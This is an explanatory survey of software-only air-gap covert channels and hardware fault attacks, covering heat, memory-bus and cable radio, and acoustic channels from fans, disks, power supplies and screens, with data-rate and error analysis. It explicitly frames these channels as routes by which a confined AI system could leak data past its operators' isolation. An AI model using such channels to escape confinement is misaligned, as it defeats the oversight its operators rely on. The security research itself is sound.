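# Physical effects from software alone: air-gap covert channels and hardware exploits

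## How running code becomes a physical signal

An air-gap covert channel carries data out of a computer that has no network connection. A program on the computer makes the hardware give off radio waves, sound, heat, light or a magnetic field in a pattern that a nearby device picks up. In a related family of attacks, the program uses the computer's own memory or power circuits in ways that change stored data or make the hardware miscalculate. Both are software-only attacks, meaning that the attacker runs code on unmodified hardware and has no physical access to the machine at the time.

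A program without a network connection, files or a screen has lost the outputs that the machine's designers provided, but each instruction it runs still moves electric charge, and it still controls which instructions run and when. Air-gap covert channels and hardware exploits both use this control to produce physical effects through computation alone. Security researchers have asked for half a century how much an attacker can do this way, and the same question now comes up about AI systems that their developers run in isolation.

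### Confinement and TEMPEST

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) first stated the problem, in terms that had little to do with physics. A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. By extension, a confined system is a program whose operators mean it to affect nothing outside its machine except through approved outputs.

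Lampson's list of leaks includes files and messages, but also less obvious paths. The program could encode data in the bill for its services, which the program's owner has to see. Or it could vary how much it computes and how much it waits for input and output, slowing down and speeding up the whole machine, and a second program could read the message by monitoring the machine's performance. Lampson called paths of this last kind covert channels, "not intended for information transfer at all". He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The supervisor (roughly, the operating system) could make a confined program's load follow the customer's specification by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses, but this might waste a lot of the machine's capacity. His less wasteful alternative was to accept some leakage and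 limit its rate.

Engineers had by then known for thirty years that machines leak information even when no program makes them do so, but the knowledge was secret. *TEMPEST*, an internal history by the US National Security Agency, begins in a Bell laboratory during the Second World War, where a researcher was testing a device that enciphered teletype messages. An oscilloscope well away from the device showed a spike at each step of its operation, and the researcher worked out the message from those spikes. The Army's Signal Corps did not believe this mattered in the field. Bell's engineers then set up in a building about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre in New York, recorded signals for about an hour, and recovered about 75% of the text within another three or four hours.

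Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering its power and signal lines, and masking its emissions with other signals. The modified machine was so enclosed that it had trouble shedding heat. The Signal Corps rejected it and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. When the CIA rediscovered the effect in 1951, it reported reading text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Government engineers went on to test cipher machines, and all of them radiated. On some, the power line voltage also varied with the number of moving rotors, and microphones in the same room could pick up usable machine noise. TEMPEST was the covername for the problem of compromising radiation. The history dates from 1972, according to Hackaday's *TEMPEST*, and the NSA declassified it on April 29, 2008, according to Interference Technology's *National Security Agency Declassifies Report on TEMPEST*.

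In the TEMPEST cases, no software on the machine helps the eavesdropper, who can only pick up what leaks by accident. An untrustworthy program of the kind Lampson described can use the same emissions to send data deliberately.

### From instructions to emissions

A processor consists largely of transistors that switch in step with a clock. *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how this switching produces a radio signal. At each tick, the switching circuits draw a pulse of current from the metal rails that carry power across the chip. Changing current radiates, so the chip gives off a faint radio signal at the clock frequency. Different instructions activate different circuits and draw different amounts of current, so the signal's strength varies with the code being run, which is amplitude modulation, as in AM radio.

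A loop that repeats every *T* seconds produces extra peaks in the radio spectrum at *f* ± *n*/*T*, where *f* is the clock frequency and *n* is 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the loop repeats 100,000 times a second on a 1 GHz clock, the first pair of peaks lies 100 kHz to either side of 1 GHz. Strict repetition concentrates the energy in a few tall peaks, while irregular work spreads it into a broad hump. An idle core produces a single clean peak, or none if the processor has switched off its clock. Bae and colleagues, who wanted to detect abnormal software from outside the machine, tested their method with probes close to the chip of a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small single-board computer. Cables and the wiring between processor and memory also radiate when their current changes, and they are much longer antennas than the rails on a chip.

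The power that a processor draws ends up as heat. Guri (2015), in *BitWhisper*, gives the usual approximation for the part that depends on switching:

P ≈ α · C · f · V²

Here P is the power in watts, α the share of the circuitry that is active, C the capacitance that switching charges, f the clock frequency and V the voltage. More work raises α, and modern processors often raise f and V under load. The current also produces a magnetic field that strengthens and weakens with it. The workload affects fan noise indirectly, because fan speed depends mainly on processor temperature and a faster fan is louder. *SmartAttack* (2025) also lists channels in which malware makes a computer's components vibrate and a nearby device's accelerometer detects the motion.

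Programs can often produce physical signals without special permission. Guri found that a program could use a computer's processor as a heat source even from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no direct control over the real processor.

### Sending bits by working and resting

Suppose the message is 1011, and the sender and receiver have agreed on time slots of one second. The program runs the processor at full load for the first second, idles for the next, and returns to full load for the third and fourth. A receiver measuring a quantity that rises and falls with the load, such as radio strength, current or temperature, gets high, low, high, high and records 1011. Engineers call this on-off keying. The sender starts with a fixed pattern of bits, called the preamble, so that the receiver can find where the message begins.

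*Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms* (Masti, Rai and colleagues, 2015) describes how heat carried data between two programs on one server chip. The programs had separate processor cores and separate memory, so they shared no ordinary resource. The sender ran a heavy decryption routine to send a 1 and stayed idle to send a 0. The receiver, on the neighbouring core, could read only its own core's temperature sensor, which has a resolution of about 1 °C. It interpreted a rise as a 1, a fall as a 0, and no change as a repeat of the last bit.

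Masti and colleagues could decode nothing with slots under 250 milliseconds. At 750 milliseconds, or 1.33 bits per second, about 11% of the bits arrived wrong. With the receiver two cores away, they needed 1.5-second slots and still had 18% errors. At three cores, even slots that long failed. These figures are for a quiet machine, and other programs would add heat. The paper puts the useful rate after error correction at 0.33 bits per second, which looks like a slip. Its Hamming(7,4) code sends seven bits for every four of data, so it keeps 4/7 of the raw rate, or about 0.76 bits per second, before any allowance for blocks that the code fails to repair. Fixing this apparent slip in the same way would raise the paper's headline figure, 12.5 bits per second for two programs taking turns on one core, to about 29.

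That example sent nothing from one computer to another, but the same scheme works in other media. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) had a computer switch an attached USB device between an active state for 1 and an inactive state for 0. A phone on the cable registered the bits as changes in its charging state at 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second, and a USB mouse showed them visibly at 1 bit per second. These rates are too slow for documents, but a 128-bit encryption key takes under nine minutes at 0.25 bits per second.

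### Channels, faults and what the attacker already has

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and less trusted computers. A covert channel, as the term is now used, is a path not meant for communication that a program on the machine deliberately uses to send data. A side channel is a leak of information that no program sends deliberately. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) makes the same distinction, between deliberate encoding by a compromised device and leakage that arises from the physics of computation. By this definition, the Bell cipher machine had a side channel, and the decryption routine of Masti and colleagues was the sending end of a covert channel, although they often write "side channel" for both. An emission channel is a covert channel that carries data through a physical emission such as radio, sound, heat or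 a magnetic field.

A fault attack makes hardware compute or store something wrong, to the attacker's advantage. The best-known example is Rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to some rows of a computer's main memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. The attack requires no outgoing signal or receiver, because the altered state is itself the result. A flipped bit in the right place can give a program rights that nobody granted it, which is called privilege escalation. Fault attacks were once associated with laboratory equipment such as pulse generators. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* notes that an attacker can produce the same effects without physical interaction if a device lets software set its power or clock frequency.

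Nearly all research on air-gap covert channels and hardware exploits assumes that the attacker's code is already running on the target. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) divides an attack on an isolated network into infiltration, data collection and exfiltration. Work on emission channels begins at exfiltration, after someone has brought the malware in on a USB drive, through a supplier or with an insider's help. Choi and colleagues put infection outside the scope of their paper, and their program has administrator rights from the start.

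Emission channels also need a receiver within reach. BitWhisper passes heat between two desktop computers, both of which carry the attacker's software. The three receivers in SPECTER are a phone on the charging cable (with the attacker's app on it, or with its screen in view), a camera or observer with a clear line of sight, and a radio antenna that touched the cable in the experiment. The switching can also trigger notifications or interrupt the device, so the attacker may have to wait until nobody is at the desk. These conditions are hard for a spy to meet. A confined system is already on the sending machine because the operators installed it there, but it still needs a receiver, which is harder to arrange.

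### How many bits a channel can carry

Lampson's fallback of capping the leak requires a way to say how much a channel can carry at most. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had supplied one. The version that engineers use for a simple noisy channel is the Shannon–Hartley formula:

C = B · log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity, the highest rate in bits per second at which data can be sent with arbitrarily few errors. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range the channel passes. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the background noise. Lundheim stresses in *On Shannon and "Shannon's formula"* that both powers are those at the receiver, so distance and walls lower the ratio by weakening the signal. The engineer Ralph Hartley contributed the proportionality to bandwidth in the 1920s, and the treatment of noise came later.

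With a bandwidth of 1 kHz and a signal as strong as the noise, SNR is 1, log₂(2) is 1, and the capacity is 1,000 bits per second. Tripling the signal power only doubles the capacity, since log₂(4) is 2. With a signal a hundred times weaker than the noise, the capacity is still about 14 bits per second. It reaches zero only when the signal does. Lampson made the same point about system load, where any effect, however small, can carry a message with suitable coding. The formula assumes ideal coding and noise of a particular statistical form, whereas experimenters report the rates their equipment achieved, usually with some errors remaining.

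The SNR term limits side-channel eavesdroppers most. According to *Injected and Leaked* (2026), a conventional passive eavesdropper can only respond to a weak signal by looking for a better receiver. In a covert channel, the sender can make the signal easier to receive by holding each bit for longer or by choosing strictly repetitive work, whose energy Bae and colleagues found concentrated in a few tall peaks.

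In a slow medium, the bandwidth term limits capacity. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, observed that a signal confined to frequencies below B cannot change substantially in less than 1/(2B) seconds, which is half a cycle of the highest frequency. Heat changes slowly because material has to warm up and cool down. In the server chip of Masti and colleagues, the core lost most of its extra warmth within 25 milliseconds of the end of the work, but the last 3 °C took another 11 seconds to fade, and that leftover heat interferes with the bits that follow. Between two computer cases the delays are far longer. If a readable change takes ten minutes, B is 1/1,200 Hz, and at an SNR of 1 the capacity is 3 bits per hour. A signal a thousand times stronger than the noise would raise it only to about 30 bits per hour, because capacity grows only logarithmically with signal strength.

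In *The Security Risks of Power Measurements in Multicores*, Miedl and Thiele (2018) studied a covert channel that uses a processor's power readings instead of its temperature. Power changes almost as soon as the workload does. They estimated the channel's capacity at around 2,000 bits per second, depending on the platform, and achieved up to 1,000 bits per second with an error rate below 15%. By comparison, Masti and colleagues achieved one or two bits per second using heat passing between neighbouring cores.

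## Radio signals from memory and cables

A radio signal can carry data faster than heat can, because its strength changes almost as soon as the current producing it does. It can also cross a room or pass through a wall. Researchers have made radio transmitters from two parts found in nearly every desktop computer, the monitor cable and the wiring between the processor and main memory.

### The monitor cable

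In 1985 Wim van Eck used a modified television set to reconstruct the image on a computer display from the display's radio emissions. *Soft Tempest* (1998), by Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson, turned this side channel into a covert channel by using software to control the emissions. According to *AirHopper* (2014), by Guri, Kedma and colleagues, Kuhn and Anderson showed that a program can manipulate many of a PC's compromising emanations, for attack or defence. In 2001 Erik Thiele's open-source program Tempest for Eliza used a monitor to play music on a nearby AM radio.

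A computer sends each picture to its monitor pixel by pixel, as a changing voltage on the cable. At 1,024 by 768 pixels and 60 pictures a second, it sends about 47 million visible pixels a second. A pattern of alternating black and white pixels makes the voltage swing tens of millions of times a second, and the cable radiates at that frequency. Because the voltage jumps between two levels instead of rising and falling smoothly, the cable also radiates strongly at multiples of that frequency. With a suitable picture, one of these frequencies falls in the FM broadcast band, around 100 MHz, where an FM radio can receive it.

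AirHopper used this to send data to phones with FM radios, which employees carry into the building themselves. The phone's radio chip passes on only sound, so the program encoded its data as audio tones. Guri and colleagues, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, reported 13 to 60 bytes per second (104 to 480 bits) at 1 to 7 metres. The phone could receive the signal up to about 7 metres from three shielded cables and up to 22 metres from an unshielded VGA extension cable. At these limits, about 98% or more of the bytes still arrived correctly, at about 14 bytes per second. A 100-byte password file took 8 seconds to send, and a half-megabyte document took almost 11 hours.

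The cable carries the signal whether or not the monitor is on, so the pattern does not have to be visible. The range depends on the phone's headphone cable, which serves as its antenna. The evaluation used one monitor and one model of phone. The team also found that phones in adjacent rooms could pick up signals from long, unshielded projector cables, but reported no error rates for this.

### Why memory traffic radiates

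The memory bus, a set of parallel lines that connects the processor to the memory modules, is part of the circuit board, so it is harder to replace with a better-shielded version than a monitor cable is. A clock times the traffic on these lines, so their radio emission is concentrated around the clock frequency, as a processor's is, and also around multiples of that frequency. The bus emits a weak signal whenever the computer is on, and the signal gets stronger when a program reads or writes a lot of data.

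Modern memory transfers data twice per clock cycle, once as the clock signal rises and once as it falls. A DDR3-1600 module makes 1,600 million transfers a second on an 800 MHz clock. DDR4-2400 runs on a 1,200 MHz clock, and twice that frequency is 2.4 GHz, which is in a band used by Wi-Fi. The computer can produce a signal in that band without Wi-Fi hardware.

In on-off keying, the program moves data through memory to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0. It needs no administrator rights, because any program may use its own memory heavily.

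In 2020, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos showed in *BitJabber* that data can be encoded in the positions of the signal's peaks around the memory clock frequency. On a desktop with an 800 MHz memory clock, they repeated a short series of memory accesses about 2.86 million times a second. The first pair of peaks appeared 2.86 MHz to either side of the clock frequency, as the formula *f* ± *n*/*T* predicts. Slower repetition moved the peaks closer to the clock frequency. A sender can therefore use one repetition rate for 0 and another for 1, a method called frequency-shift keying. With eight rates, each time slot carries three bits.

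To comply with limits on radio interference, many computers constantly vary their clock frequency slightly. This spreads the signal's energy over a wide range, leaving little at any one frequency, and unintentionally makes the signal harder to receive. But the variation follows a repeating pattern, which BitJabber's receiver estimates from the recording and reverses. This concentrates the clock signal back into a narrow peak and spreads out unrelated noise, which didn't follow the pattern.

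### The memory channels in the laboratory

In *GSMem*, Guri, Kachlon and colleagues (2015) used memory traffic to transmit at mobile-phone frequencies. They intended the signal for nearby phones, but the longest range, over 30 metres, required a dedicated receiver. According to Zhan and colleagues, the team reported an error rate of 0.087% at 1,000 bits per second with a software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver in which a computer program does most of the tuning and decoding.

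William Entriken's System Bus Radio is a published software library that other people can try on their own machines. Entriken used it to transmit a version of "Mary Had a Little Lamb" over about two metres, or one metre through a drywall partition. Because a listener can recognise a tune through heavy noise, the demonstration confirms that an ordinary program can produce a radio signal but does not establish a data rate or error rate.

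In *AIR-FI*, Guri (2020) targeted Wi-Fi frequencies because offices are full of devices that can receive them. He tested four workstations. Two had DDR4-2400 memory, which emits in the Wi-Fi band without adjustment. The other two had slower DDR3 memory, which he overclocked to bring its emissions into that band. The longest range, 8 metres, came from one of the overclocked machines. Changing the memory speed can involve the computer's firmware settings, so the 8-metre result does not fit well with the paper's claim that the sender needs no special privileges.

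The paper lists smartphones, laptops and smart household devices as possible receivers. The experiments used a software-defined radio and a USB Wi-Fi adapter with an external antenna, both connected to a workstation. The adapter's chip can report how much energy it detects at each frequency. An attacker might have to compromise the firmware of an infected phone's Wi-Fi chip to get this information, a step Guri did not test. He also did not report any test through a wall.

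The AIR-FI error rates also seem to be based on little data. For the two DDR4 machines tested with the software-defined radio, every non-zero error rate is a multiple of 1/80 (1.25%, 3.75%, 8.75% and 22.5%), which suggests that some tests used as few as 80 bits. A test of 80 bits could show no errors even if the true error rate were almost 4%. On one machine, reception was error-free at 90 centimetres, where the signal was about 3 times as strong as the noise, but 8.75% of the bits were wrong at 180 centimetres, where the signal was 100 times as strong as the noise. Guri notes that signal quality varied with the receiver's position, and small samples would add to the variation in error rates.

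Four years later, Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, tested three PCs with a better software-defined radio. At 1,000 bits per second, the signal was usable only to 3 metres. At 200 bits per second, two of the three machines reached 4.5 metres, with error rates of 3% and 4%. The range reached 7 metres only at 100 bits per second, so people who quote 1,000 bits per second together with 7 metres are combining two different tests. At 5,000 bits per second and above, usually more than 5% of the bits were wrong. The paper reports no test through a wall.

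Zhan and colleagues tested BitJabber in an office on two ordinary Dell desktops with DDR3 memory. They measured the fastest rates with the antenna close to the computer, at the spot where the signal was strongest. In a more realistic test, they put the computer half a metre from a 15-centimetre concrete wall and the receiver in the next office. They did not report results for the eight-rate version through the wall, so the figure of 300,000 bits per second applies only at close range. They also did not measure how errors increase with distance in open air.

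| Channel and sender | Receiver | Distance | Bits per second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper, shielded VGA cable | Phone with FM radio | 7 m | about 114 | 2.3% of bytes |
| AIR-FI, DDR4 workstation | Software-defined radio | 1.8 m | 100 | 8.75% |
| AIR-FI, same workstation | Wi-Fi adapter | 1.8 m | 1 | 0% |
| AIR-FI, overclocked DDR3 workstation | Software-defined radio | 8 m | 100 | 0% |
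| AIR-FI, same overclocked workstation | Wi-Fi adapter | 8 m | 1 | 0% |
| RAMBO, three PCs | Software-defined radio | 3 m | 1,000 | 2–4% |
| RAMBO, three PCs | Software-defined radio | 7 m | 100 | 0% |
| BitJabber, two desktops | Software-defined radio | Point-blank | 300,000 | 0.1% and 0.94% |
| BitJabber, two desktops | Software-defined radio | Next room, through concrete | 100,000 | 0.3% and 0.5% |

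### Why the rates differ so much

All the memory channels rely on the same physical effect, but their rates range from 1 to 300,000 bits per second, partly because of differences in the receiver. With the same AIR-FI workstation, the software-defined radio received 100 bits per second and the Wi-Fi adapter 1 or 10, depending on how it scanned. A Wi-Fi chip reports the energy on a channel only at intervals, which are long when it has to sweep all channels. With one of the overclocked machines, the adapter reached 16 bits per second, but with 4% to 15% errors.

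Distance reduces a channel's capacity much less than it reduces the signal-to-noise ratio. RAMBO's signal-to-noise ratio fell from 38 dB at half a metre to 8 dB at 7 metres, which means the signal went from about 6,300 times the noise power to about 6 times. By the Shannon–Hartley formula, this drop reduces the capacity of a channel of fixed bandwidth by a factor of only about 4.4. Guri lowered the bit rate by a factor of ten between 3 and 7 metres, partly because longer bits gave a simple receiver a clearer signal.

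Bandwidth matters far more. The signals from the two DDR4 machines in AIR-FI occupied about 1 kHz, whereas BitJabber's fastest version affected almost all of a 25 MHz range. At the same signal-to-noise ratio, a signal 25,000 times as wide can carry 25,000 times as much data.

The measurements suggest that BitJabber's speed comes more from its receiver than from frequency-shift keying. When Zhan and colleagues used plain on-off keying with their own sender and receiver, only 0.4% of the bits were wrong at 100,000 bits per second. GSMem also uses on-off keying, but when they ran it at the same rate on the same computer, 48% of the bits were wrong, which is little better than guessing. GSMem's receiver detects a general rise in signal strength near the clock frequency. BitJabber's receiver first reverses the variation in the clock and then detects peaks at known distances from the clock frequency,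 so it picks up much less noise. Frequency-shift keying with eight repetition rates then tripled the speed, from 100,000 to 300,000 bits per second.

### How long a key or a program takes

At 3 metres, RAMBO sent 1,000 bits per second, and 2% to 4% of the bits were wrong. A 4,096-bit encryption key would take about 4 seconds to send at that speed, but it would arrive with roughly 80 to 160 errors and be useless. RAMBO's messages include a check that can reveal some errors but cannot repair them. A one-megabyte program, which is 8 million bits, would take 2.2 hours.

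Correcting errors requires extra bits. In theory, a channel that flips 2% of its bits at random can deliver correct data at no more than 86% of its raw rate, and one that flips 4% at no more than 76%. At these limits, the key takes about 5 seconds and the program between 2.6 and 2.9 hours, though practical codes take longer. At 7 metres and 100 bits per second, the key takes 41 seconds and the program 22 hours.

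At its through-the-wall rate, BitJabber would need 80 seconds to send the program, not counting error correction. A Wi-Fi adapter receiving 1 bit per second would need a little over an hour for the key and about three months for the program. Every channel in the table is therefore fast enough to leak secrets such as keys and passwords, but only BitJabber is fast enough to move software or large documents during a short visit.

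### Cases, noise and the receiver

The two Dell desktops had metal cases, but their signals still passed through the concrete. One radiated more strongly than the other, which Zhan and colleagues attributed partly to a case that shielded less well. Guri found that copper shielding designed to stop radio waves effectively blocked RAMBO's signal, although slowly changing magnetic fields pass through shielded enclosures much more easily.

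Background noise is a stronger objection to some channels than to others. BitJabber worked in an office with electrical wiring in the wall and a strong signal of unknown origin near 800 MHz, but success in one office is weak evidence that it would work in another. Yu, Fu and colleagues, in a paper led from Clemson University, argue that the attack is less convincing for real sites because most earlier work on memory radiation assumed an ideal radio environment and a stationary sender and receiver.

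Noise also comes from inside the computer. When Guri ran heavy calculations alongside the AIR-FI sender, the signal-to-noise ratio fell to 4.8 dB with six busy cores and 3.1 dB with eight, which means the signal had about three times and twice the power of the noise. Running in a virtual machine made almost no difference to AIR-FI, and RAMBO's error rate stayed below 1% in one. However, Guri warns that a heavy load on the host computer, or memory activity in another virtual machine, might interrupt the signal. *NoiseHopper*, a paper on a rival channel, lists interruption by other processes among the weaknesses of earlier designs. A busy server would probably transmit much less reliably than the workstations in these experiments, but the published tests do not measure the difference.

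Having a suitable receiver within range remains the hardest condition to meet. AirHopper needs an infected phone with an FM radio and, for its full range, a headphone cable. AIR-FI needs an infected Wi-Fi device that exposes low-level radio measurements. The faster channels need a software-defined radio and an antenna, which somebody has to bring within a few metres or into the next room. The researchers placed and operated their own receivers, so the experiments don't show how often an attacker could do this unnoticed. For a program with nobody outside to help it, the FM and Wi-Fi channels are more relevant than the faster ones because a receiver might already be in the room, though it would still have to be running software that listens for the signal.

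### Tests by other groups

The best independent check of GSMem is the comparison in BitJabber, by Zhan and colleagues at Vanderbilt and Texas Tech, who had no part in the original work. They confirmed that the channel exists, but its quality depended heavily on the computer. At 1,000 bits per second with the antenna in the best position, they measured a bit error rate of 4.7% on one desktop, about fifty times what the GSMem team had reported, and no errors on the other. Through the concrete wall, the bit error rates were 38% and 5.5%, respectively.

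Zhan and colleagues suggest that their cheaper receiver and noisier surroundings explain the gap on the first desktop. They were also comparing a competing design with their own, and its developers might have tuned it better. Still, the two desktops differed far more than a single published error rate would suggest. The other channels were each tested on one to four machines, so the same caution applies to them.

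No unconnected group is known to have re-tested AirHopper, AIR-FI or RAMBO. All three come from the same laboratory at Ben-Gurion University, and AIR-FI and RAMBO have a single author. GSMem and BitJabber make the underlying effect hard to doubt, because separate teams produced usable signals from memory traffic on different machines. There is no known independent confirmation of RAMBO's 7-metre range, AIR-FI's 8-metre range or BitJabber's speed. Yu and colleagues work on the same kind of radiation as BitJabber, but one of them, Zhenkai Zhang, also co-wrote BitJabber.

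## Sound from speakers, fans, disks, power supplies and screens

Microphones are far more common than the radios that the memory channels need. Nearly every phone, laptop and smartwatch contains one, and people carry these devices into offices every day. To send data by sound, a computer needs only a part that vibrates, such as a loudspeaker. When high-security sites banned loudspeakers, researchers found that fans, disks, power supplies and screens could also send data.

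### Laptops with speakers and microphones

Most adults cannot hear sound above 18 to 20 kHz, but ordinary laptop speakers can produce it and laptop microphones can record it. *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air* (Hanspach and Goetz, 2014) describes a network of five standard Lenovo laptops that communicated in this range. Hanspach and Goetz, who worked at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, had published a first version of the results in 2013. Their software was developed for underwater communication, which relies on sound because sea water absorbs radio waves. The sender switches between dozens of frequencies, so noise at any one of them corrupts only part of a message.

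Two laptops facing each other in a 25-metre corridor transferred about 20 bits per second over 19.7 metres with no bit errors, using frequencies slightly below 20 kHz. With the whole signal above 20 kHz, the range dropped to 8.2 metres, partly because the laptops' audio hardware gets weaker at higher frequencies. Purpose-built ultrasonic transmitters could do better, but somebody would have to install them, so an attack using them would not be software-only.

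Hanspach and Goetz also relayed messages through a chain of laptops in offices and laboratories, with gaps of 2.8 to 6.2 metres between laptops. Each packet held at most 11 characters and took about 6 seconds to send, so a message that made three hops took 18 seconds. A program on the first laptop recorded what the user typed, and the last laptop emailed it out over the internet. Speech in the room made little difference, but a person walking between two laptops could block the signal, and the sender then had to repeat the packet. Sound reflected from walls and doors did not give a working connection.

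According to *MOSQUITO* (2018), by Guri, Solewicz and Elovici, Luke Deshotels reached 30 metres with smartphones. *MOSQUITO* describes a method that needs no microphone. A loudspeaker turns a changing voltage into movement of a membrane, but it also works in reverse, producing a small voltage when sound moves the membrane. Malware on the receiving computer can therefore use the loudspeaker as a crude microphone.

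### Fans and disks

Some secure sites remove loudspeakers and disable the audio chip, which security engineers call an audio gap. Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016), in *Fansmitter*, got around it by changing the speed of a computer's cooling fans. Each blade pushes air as it passes the fixed parts of the housing, and the fan's main tone is the rate at which the blades pass:

f = n · R / 60

Here f is the pitch in hertz, n the number of blades and R the speed in revolutions per minute. A seven-blade fan produces about 117 Hz at 1,000 revolutions per minute and 525 Hz at 4,500. The program controls the pitch through the fan speed, using one speed for 0 and another for 1. The noise also grows with roughly the fifth power of the speed, so a 60% increase in speed makes the sound about ten times as powerful.

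A fan takes seconds to speed up or slow down, which limits the data rate. In a laboratory with seven workstations and running air conditioning, a phone received 15 bits per minute at 1 metre and about 10 at 4 and 8 metres. At 10 bits per minute, a 128-bit key takes 13 minutes and a 4,096-bit key almost 7 hours. The evidence for these rates is thin, because each published recording contains only eight alternating bits and the team reported no error rates. The text describing the 8-metre test also gives the distance as 4 metres, which is probably a slip. The program needs a driver that lets it set the fan speed, and it cannot control older fans that have no control wire.

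Hard disks offer a somewhat faster channel. A disk stores data in circular tracks on spinning platters, and a mechanical arm moves the reading head from track to track. A program can make the arm move, and so make noise, by asking for data on another track. Software cannot change the pitch of the platters' hum, which is constant at 120 Hz for a disk that spins 7,200 times a minute. In *DiskFiltration* (2016), Guri, Solewicz and colleagues used the arm for on-off keying, with movement for a 1 and stillness for a 0.

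The program cannot choose the pitch here, so the team measured it and found the clearest tone near 2,080 Hz. One cycle at that pitch lasts 0.48 milliseconds, which the team linked to the time the arm needs to reach an adjacent track. The receiver can pick out a faint tone by ignoring all other frequencies. In a recording made very close to a disk, this filtering raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.5 dB to 12 dB (from 1.4 to 16 times the noise power).

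Guri and colleagues report 180 bits per minute at up to 2 metres, but their published tests do not show that rate at that distance. They found that 180 bits per minute worked in quiet places. In the 2-metre test, six bits took 9 seconds, which is 40 bits per minute. Tests on four other internal disks ran at 12 to 20 bits per minute at a metre or less. Solid-state drives have no moving parts, so a computer with only these drives cannot send data this way.

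### Power supplies and screens

A power supply can make sound without its fan, because changing current makes some of its components vibrate. In a transformer, magnetic forces push and pull the coils. Ceramic capacitors are piezoelectric, meaning they change shape slightly when the voltage across them changes, and this shakes the circuit board. These vibrations make some chargers and computers whine.

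*POWER-SUPPLaY* (Guri, 2020) turns this whine into a signal. A program switches the processor between work and rest thousands of times a second, so the demand for current rises and falls at the same rate and makes the components vibrate at that pitch. The program can send 0 and 1 as two different pitches, and it needs no special permissions. Guri also used this method to play part of "Happy Birthday". Using more of the processor makes the sound louder. At 20 centimetres from one desktop, the signal's power rose from about 30 times that of the noise (15 dB) with one core to about 500 times (27 dB) with eight.

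The paper's abstract gives a range of 5 metres and a maximum rate of 50 bits per second, while its conclusion gives 2.5 metres at the same rate. The measurements support neither combination. At 50 bits per second, a small desktop reached only 1 metre, where 10% of the bits were wrong. The longest range was 6 metres, from one desktop sending 5 bits per second with 1.2% errors. That desktop is missing from the paper's list of test machines. Guri chose the other machines for the data tests partly because their signals were strong.

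Other researchers have confirmed that the noise a computer makes under load carries information. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of acoustic side channels, that Adi Shamir and others extracted encryption keys by listening to a laptop's processor.

Monitors contain coils and capacitors too. Guri (2024), in *PIXHELL Attack*, made these components vibrate by displaying black and white stripes. A white pixel needs more power than a black one, and the monitor processes the picture row by row, so the current it draws rises and falls with the stripes. Narrower stripes give a higher pitch. A screen with 1,050 rows that refreshes 60 times a second processes 63,000 rows a second, so stripes a few rows high produce a tone of several kilohertz.

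Guri tested four screens at 5 to 20 bits per second. At 2 metres and 20 bits per second, the signal was between 20 and 500 times as strong as the noise, depending on the screen. He reported no error rates, so the results don't show how much data arrived intact. Anyone looking at the screen can see the stripes. Guri darkened them until the screen looked almost black, but this also reduced the swings in current. On three screens, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 33–37 dB at full brightness to 4–6 dB at the darkest settings, where the signal had about three times the power of the noise.

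### A smartwatch as the receiver

In *SmartAttack* (2025), Guri returned to ordinary loudspeakers but used a smartwatch as the receiver, because it is on the wrist of someone who sits at the computer, while a phone may be in a bag or a locker. He wrote a decoding app for a watch running Wear OS, Google's smartwatch system, and sent it tones just above 18 kHz from a laptop and from separate loudspeakers.

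When the laptop sent 5 bits per second, the watch received every bit at distances up to 9 metres. At 50 bits per second, 12.5% of the bits were wrong at 6 metres and nothing usable arrived at 8, yet there were no errors at 9. Guri suggests that reflections may have helped at 9 metres. Small samples may also explain these results, as with AIR-FI, because the error rates suggest that some tests used as few as 24 bits.

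Reception depends heavily on the watch's position. Guri recorded the signal with the watch at eight angles to the computer, and reception was poor when the watch's microphone pointed the wrong way or the wearer's body was in between. The paper is inconsistent about which angle is best, giving 180 to 225 degrees in one passage and about 90 degrees in another.

Guri used typical absorption values to estimate how much the body weakens the signal, and did not measure this separately. A sleeve or wrist partly in the way would weaken it by 10 to 15 dB, leaving between a tenth and a thirtieth of the power. A torso between the computer and the watch could weaken it by more than 30 dB, leaving less than a thousandth. Typing close to the watch interfered very little, because most of the noise from the keys is at lower frequencies.

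### What removing the speakers achieves

| Experiment | Receiver | Distance | Bits per second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanspach and Goetz, just below 20 kHz | Laptop | 19.7 m | about 20 | None observed |
| Hanspach and Goetz, above 20 kHz | Laptop | 8.2 m | about 20 | None observed |
| Fansmitter | Phone | 1 m | 0.25 | Not reported |
| Fansmitter | Phone | 8 m | 0.17 | Not reported |
| DiskFiltration | Phone | 2 m | 0.67 | Not reported |
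| POWER-SUPPLaY, small desktop | Phone | 1 m | 50 | 10% |
| POWER-SUPPLaY, one other desktop | Phone | 6 m | 5 | 1.2% |
| PIXHELL, four screens | Phone or laptop | 2 m | 20 | Not reported |
| SmartAttack, laptop speakers | Smartwatch | 9 m | 5 | 0% |
| SmartAttack, laptop speakers | Smartwatch | 6 m | 50 | 12.5% |

Each time defenders could remove one source of sound, researchers found another. A site can replace hard disks with solid-state drives and fans with water cooling, but it cannot run a computer without a power supply. In a 2024 overview, Guri also lists graphics-card fans, CD and DVD drives and inkjet printers as sources of sound.

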